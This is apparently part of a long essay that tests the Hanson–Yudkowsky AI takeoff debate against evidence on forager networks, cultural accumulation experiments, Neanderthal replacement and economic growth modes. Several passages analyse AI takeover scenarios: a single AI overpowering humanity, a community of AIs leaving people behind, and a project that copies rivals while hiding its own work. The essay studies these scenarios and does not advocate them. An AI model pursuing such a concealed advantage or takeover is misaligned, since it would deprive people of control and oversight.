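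There is much less evidence about contact between tribes. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd cite a study of Fijian villages in which people were twice as likely to choose to learn from someone if that person came from their own village. They also point out that when people copy the majority of their group, the group's customs can stay distinct even when outsiders marry in. An idea may therefore reach a tribe long before anyone there adopts it.

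### A month in the Philippines

Electronic sensors can record who spends time near whom without relying on people's memory. In *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution* (2020), Migliano, Battiston and colleagues gave wristbands to Agta foragers in the Philippines, 53 adults in seven forest camps and 37 in three coastal camps. For a month, each wristband recorded every hour which others were within three metres.

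In the forest, 28% of all possible pairs from different camps came within three metres of each other at least once, compared with 59% of pairs from the same camp. On the coast, the figures were 56% and 85%. *Characterization of hunter-gatherer networks and implications for cumulative culture*, an earlier study of the Agta and central Africa's BaYaka, used the same kind of sensor and found that a few strong friendships between unrelated people linked the families within a camp. The sensors can't show whether two people were swapping plant remedies or just sitting by the same fire.

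### Were ice-age foragers like this?

*Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* gives several reasons why today's foragers may not be representative of the people who lived in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. Many live on land that farmers didn't want, and all of them deal with farmers and states, unlike their distant ancestors. Researchers have also concentrated on groups that eat food soon after getting it and have neglected settled foragers, who often had marked inequality and rich fishing grounds to defend.

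This could bias the results in either direction. Before farming, a tribe's neighbours were all foragers too, so they may have had more in common and more to trade. But neither the Ache nor the Hadza owned land, and people who did might have kept visitors out.

Forager societies in very different places share some features. *Hunter–gatherer foraging networks promote information transmission* draws on reports from 336 forager societies, in which bands of about ten families typically belonged to communities of three or four bands. Migliano and colleagues cite genetic evidence that people in the Upper Palaeolithic, which began around 50,000 years ago, already moved between groups in a similar way. They also mention exchange between sites up to 160 km apart in the African Middle Stone Age, which began about 320,000 years ago. Exchange over that distance doesn't prove contact between tribes, since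 bands of a single tribe, the Ache, sometimes camped 150 km apart.

Archaeology alone can't fill the gap. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that old tools show how technology changed but little about who learned from whom, while researchers can watch living foragers learn from each other but seldom see their technology change. The field studies show that people with simple tools can maintain wide networks, so it would be surprising if nobody in the Pleistocene did. They can't show how common such networks were then, or how often hostility cut them off.

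### Bigger groups in the laboratory

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how a group's size affects its skills in a 2013 experiment with 366 male students, described in Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net and then drew one on a computer. They played 15 rounds in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Larger groups improved their designs more often, and the improvements spread quickly because members copied whatever worked best, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*.

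Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) varied the number of teachers instead. Ten successive "generations" of students had to recreate a picture with image-editing software. Some could learn from one member of the previous generation and others from five. The students with five teachers improved over the generations, until the least skilled of them beat the most skilled of those with one teacher. In a second experiment, with rock-climbing knots, skill declined in both conditions, but more slowly when people had five teachers. Yong (2013) notes in *United We Improve* that the two teams worked independently.

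On this evidence, a band that cut itself off would miss out on its neighbours' inventions and be worse at keeping its own. But both experiments used tasks with one goal, where copying the best person present is a good strategy.

### When some separation helps

Copying the best person can also lead everyone to try the same approach. Derex and Boyd tested this with 144 students in groups of six, who each had 72 attempts to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. They started with six ingredients and combined them three at a time, which allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these mixtures each produced a new ingredient, which opened a separate line of further discoveries, A or B. After the third discovery in either line, students could progress only by combining A with B.

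In twelve of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every attempt. The other twelve groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts students could see only their partner's results. After that, one student at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair.

| Groups that made the third discovery | Fully connected (12 groups) | Three pairs with visits (12 groups) |
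|---|---|---|
| In line A | 6 | 11 |
| In line B | 4 | 8 |
| In both lines | 0 | 7 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, the others adopted it within two attempts almost 70% of the time. But by then the line they were following gave so much better results than starting over that nobody went back to try the other. On average, they found their best remedy by the 35th attempt. The separated pairs were slower, but they often followed different lines and could combine the two when they met. All seven groups that completed both lines went on to make a fourth discovery.

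Migliano and colleagues simulated a similar task on a computer, using the contacts they had recorded among the Agta. Simulated people mixed medicines until two of them found one that combined both lines. The table shows how many rounds this took on average.

| Who learned of each discovery | Forest camps | Coastal camps |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, immediately | 510 | 699 |
| Everyone in recorded contact with the discoverers | 177 | 517 |
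| Only the discoverers' close relatives | 61 | 99 |

In the simulation, restricting the spread of knowledge led to the final discovery much sooner, because different families kept developing different lines of medicine. But this result only measures how soon two people find the best medicine. In real life, most of the population might wait a long time for it if only relatives heard about it. The simulated people also never forgot anything.

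Both tasks were designed to require two separate lines of development. In a task by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, players could jump to any solution at any time, and the better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd think their design is closer to real technology, where one invention makes the next possible. They admit that it made copying unrealistically easy, and that small isolated groups outside a laboratory would lose skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reports a later simulation in which knowledge built up most at intermediate levels of separation.

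Separation helps only if groups make discoveries faster than the discoveries spread between them. Derex and Boyd doubt that bands within one tribe would develop very different technologies, because the bands meet too often. They expect separation to help mainly between peoples who speak different languages.

These results don't fully support either side of the takeoff debate. Yudkowsky's secretive project would avoid copying everyone else's approach, but the separated pairs in the experiment got their best results only after they met. Hanson's world of shared ideas would improve existing methods quickly, but might leave a better approach for an outsider to find. Every pair in the experiment both sent and received visitors, so the experiment didn't test a pair that learned from all the others while hiding its own work. That would be the best position for a project trying to pull ahead.

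### Tasmania and the cost of isolation

Tasmanians are the best-known case of an isolated people. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used a simpler set of tools than mainland Australians did. Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that they had lost skills because there were too few people to learn from. He did not suggest that they were less able than other people.

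In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better. If N people are learning, their average skill changes each generation by

−α + β·(0.577 + ln N).

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β measures how much the learners' results vary. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be more skilled, so the next generation has a better model to copy. Skill holds steady when the number of learners, N, equals e^(α/β − 0.577).

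If α is five times β, maintaining a skill requires about 83 learners. The number rises to about 620 at a ratio of seven and about 4,550 at a ratio of nine. Hill and colleagues used a ratio of five to argue that Ache and Hadza men, who can watch more than 300 others, could maintain and improve a skill that chimpanzees, who can watch 21, would lose. A Hadza band cut off from the others would be too small to maintain a skill at any of these ratios, and even an entire tribe might be too small at a ratio of nine.

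Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticised both the model and the example. The model works only if people seek out the most skilled person, but studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, population size would make no difference. Learners could also make up for poor teachers by practising more.

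They add that bone points are the only tool Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably around 4,000 years ago. The points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making harder things, including woven baskets, shell necklaces and bark canoes that could go to sea. If isolation had been destroying difficult skills, these should have disappeared first. This is a strong objection to using Tasmania as proof that isolation can make a group lose some of its skills, but not to the idea itself.

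Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in 2010 by counting the kinds of fishing tools in ten island societies in Oceania. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii thus had about 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool. Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people but frequent contact with its neighbours, had 43 kinds, while Manus, with 13,000 people and little contact, had 28.

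Ten societies is a small sample, and other evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population size with at least one other explanation, such as how risky the environment was. Only two, including Kline and Boyd's, found that population mattered. Neither considered that larger societies might have more specialists, who can each master a harder craft. Population size is also a poor measure of how many others people learn from, since a small tribe with open borders may have more teachers than a large tribe with closed ones.

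Even if Henrich is right about people, an AI project would avoid most of this disadvantage. Copies of a model are exact, so α is zero no matter how few people work on the project. The project would therefore keep its own discoveries, though it would still miss those made elsewhere.

### When one group replaces another

A group with better ways of doing things might win by driving out or absorbing its neighbours, even if no one copies it. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how fast this happens, using anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea. Most of the people in these records were farmers living in small, stateless groups. About 2% to 31% of groups ceased to exist each generation, depending on the region.

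Most members of a defeated group usually survived. They scattered and took refuge with relatives or friends in other groups, where they or their children adopted local customs. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a single custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such defeats, even if it helped groups win.

A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that a tenth of groups have a useful custom, and that the ratio of groups with it to groups without it rises by 10% each generation. Nine-tenths of groups will have the custom after 46 generations, or about 1,150 years. If the ratio rises by 20% each generation, this will take about 600 years.

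That is fast compared with the spread of a gene but far slower than copying, so a winning group would have to keep its advantage secret for centuries to be the only one to benefit. This is more plausible for some advantages than others. A neighbour can copy a better arrow after watching someone make it, but might not be able to copy the marriage rules and loyalties that let a group bring a thousand men to a battle. Refugees would also bring their knowledge to whoever took them in, so even a conquest could spread ideas in both directions.

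### From human networks to AI

In his book *Reflections on Intelligence*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding bases an argument about AI on how much people depend on one another. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* examines that argument. By intelligence, people usually mean the ability to achieve goals, which depends on tools. Some of these are in the brain or body, but others are physical objects, ideas learned from other people, and an economy that supplies what nobody can make alone, such as a laptop or even a pencil.

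Vinding imagines thirty people and thirty chimpanzees without anything earlier generations had learned or made, and thinks neither group would rule the Earth. In his view, people are powerful because each can become "a well-connected neuron in the collective human brain", so an AI as clever as one person would achieve little by itself. To overpower humanity, it would have to match the abilities of a whole society, and the easiest way to gain those would be to cooperate and trade with people.

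The field studies support part of this, since the Ache and Hadza evidently learn from far more than thirty people, which is roughly the size of one band. But Vinding's conclusion also requires that no single AI could contain what a society knows. He argues that most of this knowledge consists of unwritten habits and skills, such as how to turn the right handles on an oil rig, and that an AI would have to learn them by long trial and error alongside the people who already have them.

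Sotala finds this less convincing than it would once have been. Unwritten skill is mostly pattern recognition, which AI was already getting good at when he wrote. He mentions software from the AI company DeepMind that made Google's data centres 15% more power-efficient, even though engineers had already worked hard on them. If AI makes a business more profitable, its owners will install more sensors and reorganise the work to give AI the information it needs. After some decades, little of the knowledge needed to run an economy might remain only in people's heads.

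This answers Vinding's claim that AIs would go on needing people, but it doesn't show that one AI would end up with everything. If thousands of firms each collect their own data, thousands of AIs might each hold a part. Sotala suggests that AIs might at first trade with people, then increasingly with each other, until the whole community of AIs took off and left people behind. He takes this partly from J. Storrs Hall, who imagined AIs growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about five billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would rather hire another AI than wait what feels like six weeks for an hour of human work.

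A reader, Vadim Kosoy, makes the case for a single AI. He argues that societies waste much of their ability because people communicate slowly and are hard to coordinate, so a million people are far less than a million times as capable as one. An AI might avoid those problems and would start with everything humanity has written down. It could then become more capable than a whole society without belonging to one. Kosoy adds that nobody knows how intelligence scales, so this is only a possibility. Another commenter objected that AIs would still need factories and transport, which would rule out a takeoff lasting minutes or days.

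A company that runs a million copies of the same model and shares every result among them would resemble the fully connected groups in the remedy experiment, in which everyone gave up on the alternatives too early. But it could keep some copies apart and let them share results later, as the separated pairs did. The company could then have the benefits of many separate tribes without letting any rival see its work.

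## Whether one early human population replaced the others

A tribe that replaces its neighbours doesn't have to stop its useful genes from spreading to them. Replacement may also have happened on a much larger scale. A hundred thousand years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east, and at least one very small-bodied species on an Indonesian island. By 30,000 years ago, as far as anyone knows, only *Homo sapiens* was left. The history of these human populations is a better test than the chimpanzees' of whether an advantage stays in one lineage.

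### Dating bones, tools and interbreeding

Archaeologists date many bones from this period by measuring their radiocarbon, a form of carbon that decays at a known rate. Only about 0.4% of it is left after 45,000 years, so if contamination makes up 1% of the carbon in a bone that old and is modern, the bone will appear to be about 35,000 years old. Such errors are one reason to be wary of claims that a few Neanderthals outlived the rest by thousands of years. Older sites need other methods, such as measuring the energy that has built up in a burnt flint since it was last heated.

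Tools are easier to find than bones, but they don't show who made them. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) describes a cave at Ranis in Germany that contained a style of stone tool whose makers were disputed. DNA from bone fragments found with the tools showed that *Homo sapiens* had made them.

DNA can also show roughly when two populations interbred. A child with one Neanderthal parent inherits whole Neanderthal chromosomes, and each later generation reshuffles them into shorter pieces, so the length of the pieces shows roughly how many generations have passed. Some early Europeans carried long pieces, which helps to answer an early objection to the idea of interbreeding. The objection was that people outside Africa might resemble Neanderthals only because both came from the same part of a divided ancestral population.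 The review *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* explains that an early study of the Neanderthal genome couldn't rule this out. But such old ancestry would have left only tiny fragments.

Africa is harder to study because nobody has recovered human DNA more than about 15,000 years old there. Geneticists have to work out its earlier history from the DNA of living people and fairly recent skeletons.

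### One founding population or several

For a long time, the usual account was that *Homo sapiens* arose as one population in one part of Africa and then spread. *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* (Scerri, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) argues against this because modern features appear piecemeal in fossils from opposite ends of the continent. People at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco had faces much like ours about 300,000 years ago, but their braincases were long instead of round. Skulls from Florisbad in South Africa, about 260,000 years old, and Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, look different again. The full set of modern features first appears between 100,000 and 40,000 years ago.

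Stone tools show a similar pattern. Between about 300,000 and 280,000 years ago, people in Morocco, Kenya and South Africa all gave up large hand-held axes for smaller tools, some fixed to handles. Scerri and colleagues propose that deserts and forests kept many populations apart for thousands of years at a time, with occasional interbreeding.

In *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (2023), Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues tested several possible population histories against 290 genomes, including 44 from the Nama people of southern Africa. They measured how often pairs of genetic variants occur together and checked which histories would produce the same pattern. Histories with a single ancestral population fitted badly. The two that fitted best both began with two populations, or "stems", that separated more than a million years ago but continued to interbreed.

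In *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure shared by all modern humans*, Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) inferred population history from one person's genome at a time. Everyone has two copies of most of their DNA, and the more the copies differ at a given place, the longer ago they had a common ancestor. If many of those ancestors lived very long ago, the population may once have been large, or it may once have been divided. Older methods couldn't tell which, but Cousins and colleagues showed that the two cases differ in how the ancestor's age changes from one stretch of DNA to the next. They examined one person from each of 26 populations around the world, and a divided history explained all 26 genomes better than an undivided one.

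| | Ragsdale and colleagues, best-fitting history | Ragsdale and colleagues, runner-up | Cousins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations separated | About 1.7 million years ago | About 1.2 million years ago | About 1.5 million years ago |
| Interbreeding while apart | Until about 480,000 years ago | Throughout | None, by assumption |
| Populations merged | About 119,000 years ago for the Nama's ancestors, 98,000 for the other groups | No single date | About 300,000 years ago, for everyone |
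| Share of ancestry from each | 30% and 70% for the Nama, 50% and 50% for the others | Roughly 80–87% and 13–20% | About 80% and 20% |

The two teams roughly agree about the separation but not about the merger. Each made an assumption that the other avoided. Cousins and colleagues assumed no interbreeding before the merger, while Ragsdale and colleagues assumed that each stem stayed the same size. Both teams accept that the real history was probably more complicated. Neither ancestral population corresponds to any group living today. Ragsdale and colleagues estimate that only 1–4% of the genetic differences between present-day populations go back to the stems.

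In the April 2026 preprint *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution*, Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues used ancient climates and 1,242 dated archaeological finds to simulate where people could have lived over the past 200,000 years. They then checked which starting point best reproduced the genetic differences between African hunter-gatherers. A population already spread across the continent had a probability of 52%, compared with 26% for a southern origin, 21% for a northern one and 1% for an eastern one. This is fairly weak support for a continent-wide origin. The four simulations are almost identical from 200,000 years ago onwards, so the later evidence reveals little about where the species began.

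*Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* (2022) makes the case for a more local origin. It objects that it isn't very informative to say a species evolved throughout a continent of 30 million square kilometres, and argues that a more modern form probably emerged in one area and then spread, interbreeding with other populations as it went. In *Deciphering African late middle Pleistocene hominin diversity*, Mounier and Mirazón Lahr (2019) compared fossil skulls with a reconstruction of the common ancestor of all living people, and concluded that some African lineages died out without contributing to our species. *Homo naledi*, a small-brained hominin that lived in South Africa around 300,000 years ago, is probably one of them.

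### When the winner is a merger

If Cousins and colleagues are right, two populations lived apart for 1.2 million years, longer than Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* did. When they met again, neither wiped out the other, and everyone alive today descends from both. A useful gene from either population could then spread through the combined one. Someone looking only at the survivors would see a single lineage and might assume it had won by keeping its advantages to itself.

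The two populations may not have contributed equally useful genes. DNA from the smaller contributor is scarcer in and near genes than elsewhere, which suggests that natural selection removed some of it. The region around FOXP2, the gene once credited with starting language, has very little of it. But some genes that affect how neurons recognise and connect to one another have more of this DNA than expected. Nobody has shown that these variants changed how people think. If they did, part of our species' mental ability came from a population that supplied only a fifth of its ancestry.

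The closest parallel in AI would be two laboratories that develop separately, merge, and then outdo everyone else. There would still be a single winner, but only because it had gained a rival's discoveries. That fits Hanson's account of innovation better than Yudkowsky's, even though the outcome is the one Yudkowsky expected.

### What happened outside Africa

The case for replacement is much stronger outside Africa. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago. Sümer and colleagues estimate that people outside Africa today get 2–3% of their ancestry from Neanderthals. Most Africans have much less. The review *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* (2016) uses the term "leaky replacement" for this near-total replacement with a little interbreeding.

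Estimates of when the interbreeding took place have become more precise. *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating* (2021) lists an early estimate of 37,000 to 86,000 years ago and a later one of 50,000 to 60,000. Sümer and colleagues narrowed the range to between 45,000 and 49,000 years ago, using two detailed genomes from people who lived soon afterwards. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (2025) cites another recent estimate of 43,500 to 50,500 years ago. These dates don't prove that the interbreeding was brief, since interbreeding over a long period can leave much the same genetic pattern.

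All non-Africans with sequenced genomes share this episode in their ancestry, so their ancestors must have belonged to one population at the time. Any *Homo sapiens* who lived outside Africa more than 50,000 years ago must have belonged to other populations. One such group lived at Qafzeh in Israel about 95,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived in the same region tens of thousands of years later. If *Homo sapiens* had a decisive mental advantage over Neanderthals, it did not enable this group to remain there.

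Other groups disappeared after the main expansion. The people at Ranis belonged to the same small population as a woman whose skull was found at Zlatý kůň in the Czech Republic, and two of them were her fifth- or sixth-degree relatives. Sümer and colleagues found no trace of this population in later people and estimate that it had only about 300 breeding members. A man who lived at Ust'-Ishim in Siberia about 44,000 years ago also belonged to a population that left no detectable descendants. All of these people were *Homo sapiens* with the same Neanderthal ancestry as everyone else outside Africa, so a difference in brain design probably played no part in their disappearance.

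Neanderthals had also received genes from relatives of ours long before. *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins*, a preprint from March 2026, dates the split between their line and ours to about 700,000 to 800,000 years ago. It cites evidence that the two lines interbred again 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, which gave Neanderthals about 5% of their ancestry. Even after hundreds of thousands of years apart, the barrier to interbreeding was much weaker than the one between humans and chimpanzees.

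Researchers know less about Denisovans. Geneticists identified them in 2010 from a finger bone found in a Siberian cave, and in 2025 Qiaomei Fu and colleagues matched a large skull from Harbin, China, to them. Denisovans contributed a few per cent of the ancestry of people in New Guinea and much less in mainland Asia. Tibetans inherited a Denisovan gene variant that helps people live at high altitude. Nobody knows when the last Denisovans died, so researchers cannot yet say what replaced them or how fast.

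### Did modern behaviour arrive suddenly?

Richard Klein proposed that a mutation occurred about 50,000 years ago. If he is right, this history would be a strong case for a single winner, because the people who had the mutation would have spread across the world and replaced everyone who didn't. The timing fits the main expansion well. It also fits the evidence from Europe, where carvings, ornaments and new kinds of tools become common soon after *Homo sapiens* arrives.

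Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks disputed this in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They argued that the change looks sudden in Europe because new people arrived there with habits that had developed in Africa. They traced blades, pigments, fishing, bone tools and long-distance exchange in Africa back to tens or even hundreds of thousands of years before Klein's mutation, and found that these appeared at different times and places. Scerri and colleagues, including Brooks, describe later finds of the same kind, such as shell beads from both ends of the continent and engraved ochre and ostrich eggshell from South Africa.

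Klein's supporters can reply that such objects are rare before 50,000 years ago, and that some of these traditions died out. But people with fully modern brains could just as easily have left the same record if they lived in small, scattered groups. Scerri and colleagues note that people in parts of Africa kept making much the same simple tools until less than 12,000 years ago. If simple tools implied simple minds, those people would have lacked modern minds when others were about to invent farming.

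Genetic evidence also counts against Klein's hypothesis. Ragsdale and colleagues estimate that the Nama's ancestors separated from those of other Africans 110,000 to 135,000 years ago and exchanged few genes with them afterwards. The Nama speak and reason like everyone else, so a mutation 50,000 years ago would have had to reach them, and every other population on Earth, through later interbreeding. This is possible, but it is much more likely that the abilities all people share evolved before these populations separated.

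There is some evidence that the brain changed later. Braincases became rounder within our species, which Scerri and colleagues think may reflect changes in how the brain worked. But this happened very slowly, and nobody has tied it to a leap in technology. McBrearty and Brooks have the better case. If they're right, people had most of the necessary abilities tens of thousands of years before any population took over the world, so something else must explain the timing.

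### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Researchers have proposed that *Homo sapiens* had better brains or better tools, that there were simply more of them, that the climate changed, and that Neanderthals were unlucky. The genetic evidence for better brains is thin, as the discovery of healthy adults with the Neanderthal version of TKTL1 showed. Neanderthals also made jewellery and engraved rocks, according to Live Science's *Did modern humans wipe out the Neanderthals?*

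In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) modeled the replacement without giving either species an advantage. In their model, groups die out and others take their place at random, while *Homo sapiens* keep arriving from Africa. They found that this was enough for *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals under a wide range of conditions, so anyone who claims that *Homo sapiens* had an advantage should show that it explains the evidence better than migration and chance do.

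A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that Europe has a fixed number of territories, each with one band, and that every band eventually dies out. Another European band usually takes over the territory, but 5% of the time the new band comes from Africa. Each time all the territories have changed hands once, the Neanderthals keep, on average, 95% of their previous share. After 45 rounds, they hold less than 10% of the territories on average. If a band lasts a century on average, this takes 4,500 years.

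The model depends on migration going mainly one way. If Neanderthals had been moving into Africa just as often, they would have had a chance of taking over there. The most obvious reason for the imbalance is that there were many more *Homo sapiens*. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) puts the Neanderthal population at only a few thousand and that of *Homo sapiens* at ten to a hundred times as many. But the larger population also needs an explanation. Africa may have had more good land, or *Homo sapiens* may have been better at getting food from it, which is the kind of advantage the model was supposed to do without.

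Timmermann (2020) reached a very different conclusion in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, which used a computer simulation of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spreading through a changing ice-age landscape, competing for the same food and interbreeding a little. He could switch climate change, interbreeding and competition on and off to see the effect of each, as Popular Archaeology's *Supercomputer model simulations reveal cause of Neanderthal extinction* describes. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but it didn't cause the extinction as a whole. According to the abstract on the blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2020), the simulation produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* was considerably better at using scarce food. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) reports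 that Timmermann suggested the reason might be better hunting, stronger immune systems or more births. Of these, only hunting has much to do with intelligence.

Timmermann may disagree with Kolodny and Feldman partly because of the type of model he used. His simulation follows average population densities and leaves out the chance events that can wipe out a small population, so two equal competitors can coexist indefinitely. He therefore had to give one of them an advantage to explain the extinction. The simulation is good evidence that abrupt climate change alone wasn't enough, but it doesn't show that *Homo sapiens* was superior.

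The archaeologist Clive Finlayson had already objected to treating competition as the explanation whenever researchers rule out another one. He was responding to a study that found a huge volcanic eruption was not to blame for the Neanderthals' extinction. In Scientific American's *Did Modern Humans Not Environmental Catastrophe Extinguish the Neandertals?*, he said anyone who blames modern humans should "Show it!" and pointed out that ruling out one disaster doesn't rule out every other change in climate.

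Neanderthals might also have disappeared as a separate group through interbreeding. In the 2025 model, small groups of *Homo sapiens* keep joining Neanderthal communities and gradually dilute their ancestry. If each wave of newcomers supplied 10% of the next generation's genes, Neanderthal ancestry would fall below 3% after 34 waves. People today have a similar share, but the match is misleading because their share comes from an episode of interbreeding that all non-Africans have in common, not from a long series of mixtures in Europe.

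Newer evidence also counts against dilution. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, June 2026) reports genetic data from 27 Neanderthals who lived in Belgium and France during the last 12,000 years or so before Neanderthals went extinct, and finds no sign of recent *Homo sapiens* ancestry. The two peoples did have children together, since several early *Homo sapiens* in Romania and Bulgaria had Neanderthal ancestors within the previous 10 to 20 generations. Perhaps these children usually grew up among *Homo sapiens*, or the two peoples seldom met in the north-west.

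The same genomes cast doubt on the idea that Neanderthals were already dying out from poor genetic health. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026) uses maternally inherited DNA to trace most late European Neanderthals to a single expansion from south-western France about 65,000 years ago. One Neanderthal lineage had therefore largely replaced the others before *Homo sapiens* largely replaced it. Cosimo Posth, the study's senior author, said in Live Science's *'Major disruption in Neanderthal history'* that the resulting lack of diversity might have made these Neanderthals less able to survive later shocks. But Bossoms Mesa and colleagues found that harmful mutations had not built up over time, and that these Neanderthals showed none of the close inbreeding seen in Siberia.

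The best-supported explanation is that *Homo sapiens* were more numerous and kept arriving, while climate made things worse for the other populations in some places. *Homo sapiens* may also have had better technology or social organisation, but nobody has measured such an advantage.

### How quickly it happened

Sümer and colleagues estimate that *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals overlapped in Europe for at least 5,000 years, or about 200 generations. In Spain and Portugal, the change from older to newer tools lasted from about 50,000 to 38,000 years ago. The overlap may have been much shorter in any one place. Dates for bone tools from Belgium suggest that *Homo sapiens* arrived there only after the Neanderthals had gone.

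Over such a long period, a slight disadvantage is enough to cause extinction. If a population of 5,000 Neanderthals shrank by 4% each generation, only one or two would be left after 200 generations. People at the time might not have noticed such a slow decline. The Neanderthals' complete disappearance therefore doesn't show that their rivals were far ahead of them. Similarly, if one AI company eventually drove out all the others, this wouldn't prove that it had ever had a large technical lead.

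Five thousand years would also have been long enough to copy many tools. Some late Neanderthal sites in France contain blades and pendants that resemble those of *Homo sapiens*. Archaeologists disagree over whether Neanderthals copied them, invented them independently or did not make them at all. If Neanderthals did copy them, ideas spread from *Homo sapiens* to a rival population that still died out.

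## How much the first farmers, industrialists and conquerors gained

In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2011), Hanson agrees that early humans displaced nearly all their rivals, which he attributes to the rivals having few ways to help each other or share technology. He expects AI to turn out differently because he thinks first movers have gained less at each great transition since. Farming, he says, was closer to "fifty–fifty", with the first farmers taking over some territory while locals elsewhere copied and interbred with them. With industry, he says, Edinburgh gained something by being first but didn't take over the world. Northern Europe came nearer to doing so, but its regions needed one another, and outsiders could copy it.

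If this pattern continued, the first AI developers would get a modest share of the new world. Hanson offered his figures as rough estimates in a live debate. Researchers can now check them against ancient DNA and economic records.

### Three eras of growth

The comparison grew out of earlier work on economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world product, the value of everything people produce, over two million years. Three growth modes fitted the estimates well. Output doubles at regular intervals within each mode, and each new mode grows more than a hundred times as fast as the one before.

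| Mode | Time for output to double | Human generations per doubling | First movers' gain, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 9,000 | They displaced nearly everyone |
| Farming | 909 years | About 36 | About half |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About a quarter | A modest share |

World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explains the difference by modeling the change to industry as only half finished.

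If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, he combines them as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The growth rate of the total is then the average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. For farming, the best value of a was 2.4, so the new mode has 90% of the weight once it is two and a half times as large as the old one. For industry, the best value was 0.094, so the new mode would have to be about 14 billion times as large to have 90% of the weight, which takes about 34 doublings.

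Hanson reads this as evidence that farming replaced hunting while industry complemented farming. Farmers and hunters wanted the same land, so farmers gained by driving hunters off it. But factory owners needed farmers to feed their workers. Better farming also freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm equipment. This could explain why first movers gained less from industry than from farming.

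The early data can't support much precision. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two estimates of world population, ten thousand people about two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. That is 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years, or about 221,000 years each, so the doubling time of 224,000 years rests almost entirely on two guesses. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

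He also found that four modes fitted almost as well as three, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%. In the four-mode version, industry arrives in two smaller steps, with doubling times of 58 and then 15 years. If the next transition resembles one of the earlier ones, the three-mode version implies that output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the four-mode version allows doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. But one contributor to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of his own, doubted that we could learn more from sophisticated mathematics than from an informal argument when the data are so bad.

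Totals for the whole world also can't show who got the gains, so Hanson needs other evidence for his claim about first movers.

### Why the lead might shrink

He gave three reasons in *Outside View of Singularity*, a 2008 blog post. One is that fewer generations now pass before others catch up. Suppose a lead always lasts a tenth of a doubling time and the leaders raise 1% more children than their rivals. Among foragers, the lead would last about 900 generations, long enough for the leaders' numbers to grow nearly 8,000 times as much as their rivals'. Among farmers, it would last less than four generations, and the leaders' numbers would grow less than 4% more than their rivals'.

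Hanson acknowledged that this reason depends on the length of a generation. AI systems can copy themselves far faster than people have children, so even a short lead might span many generations of AI.

His other two reasons don't have this weakness. The first, which he also gave when discussing species boundaries, is that the more easily others can learn a new insight, the less its owners displace them. The second is that it is harder to displace people you depend on. Hanson thought Britain gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe because their economies were closely connected, but Western Europe gained much more relative to outsiders. As trade connects more of the world, small groups should find it harder to get far ahead.

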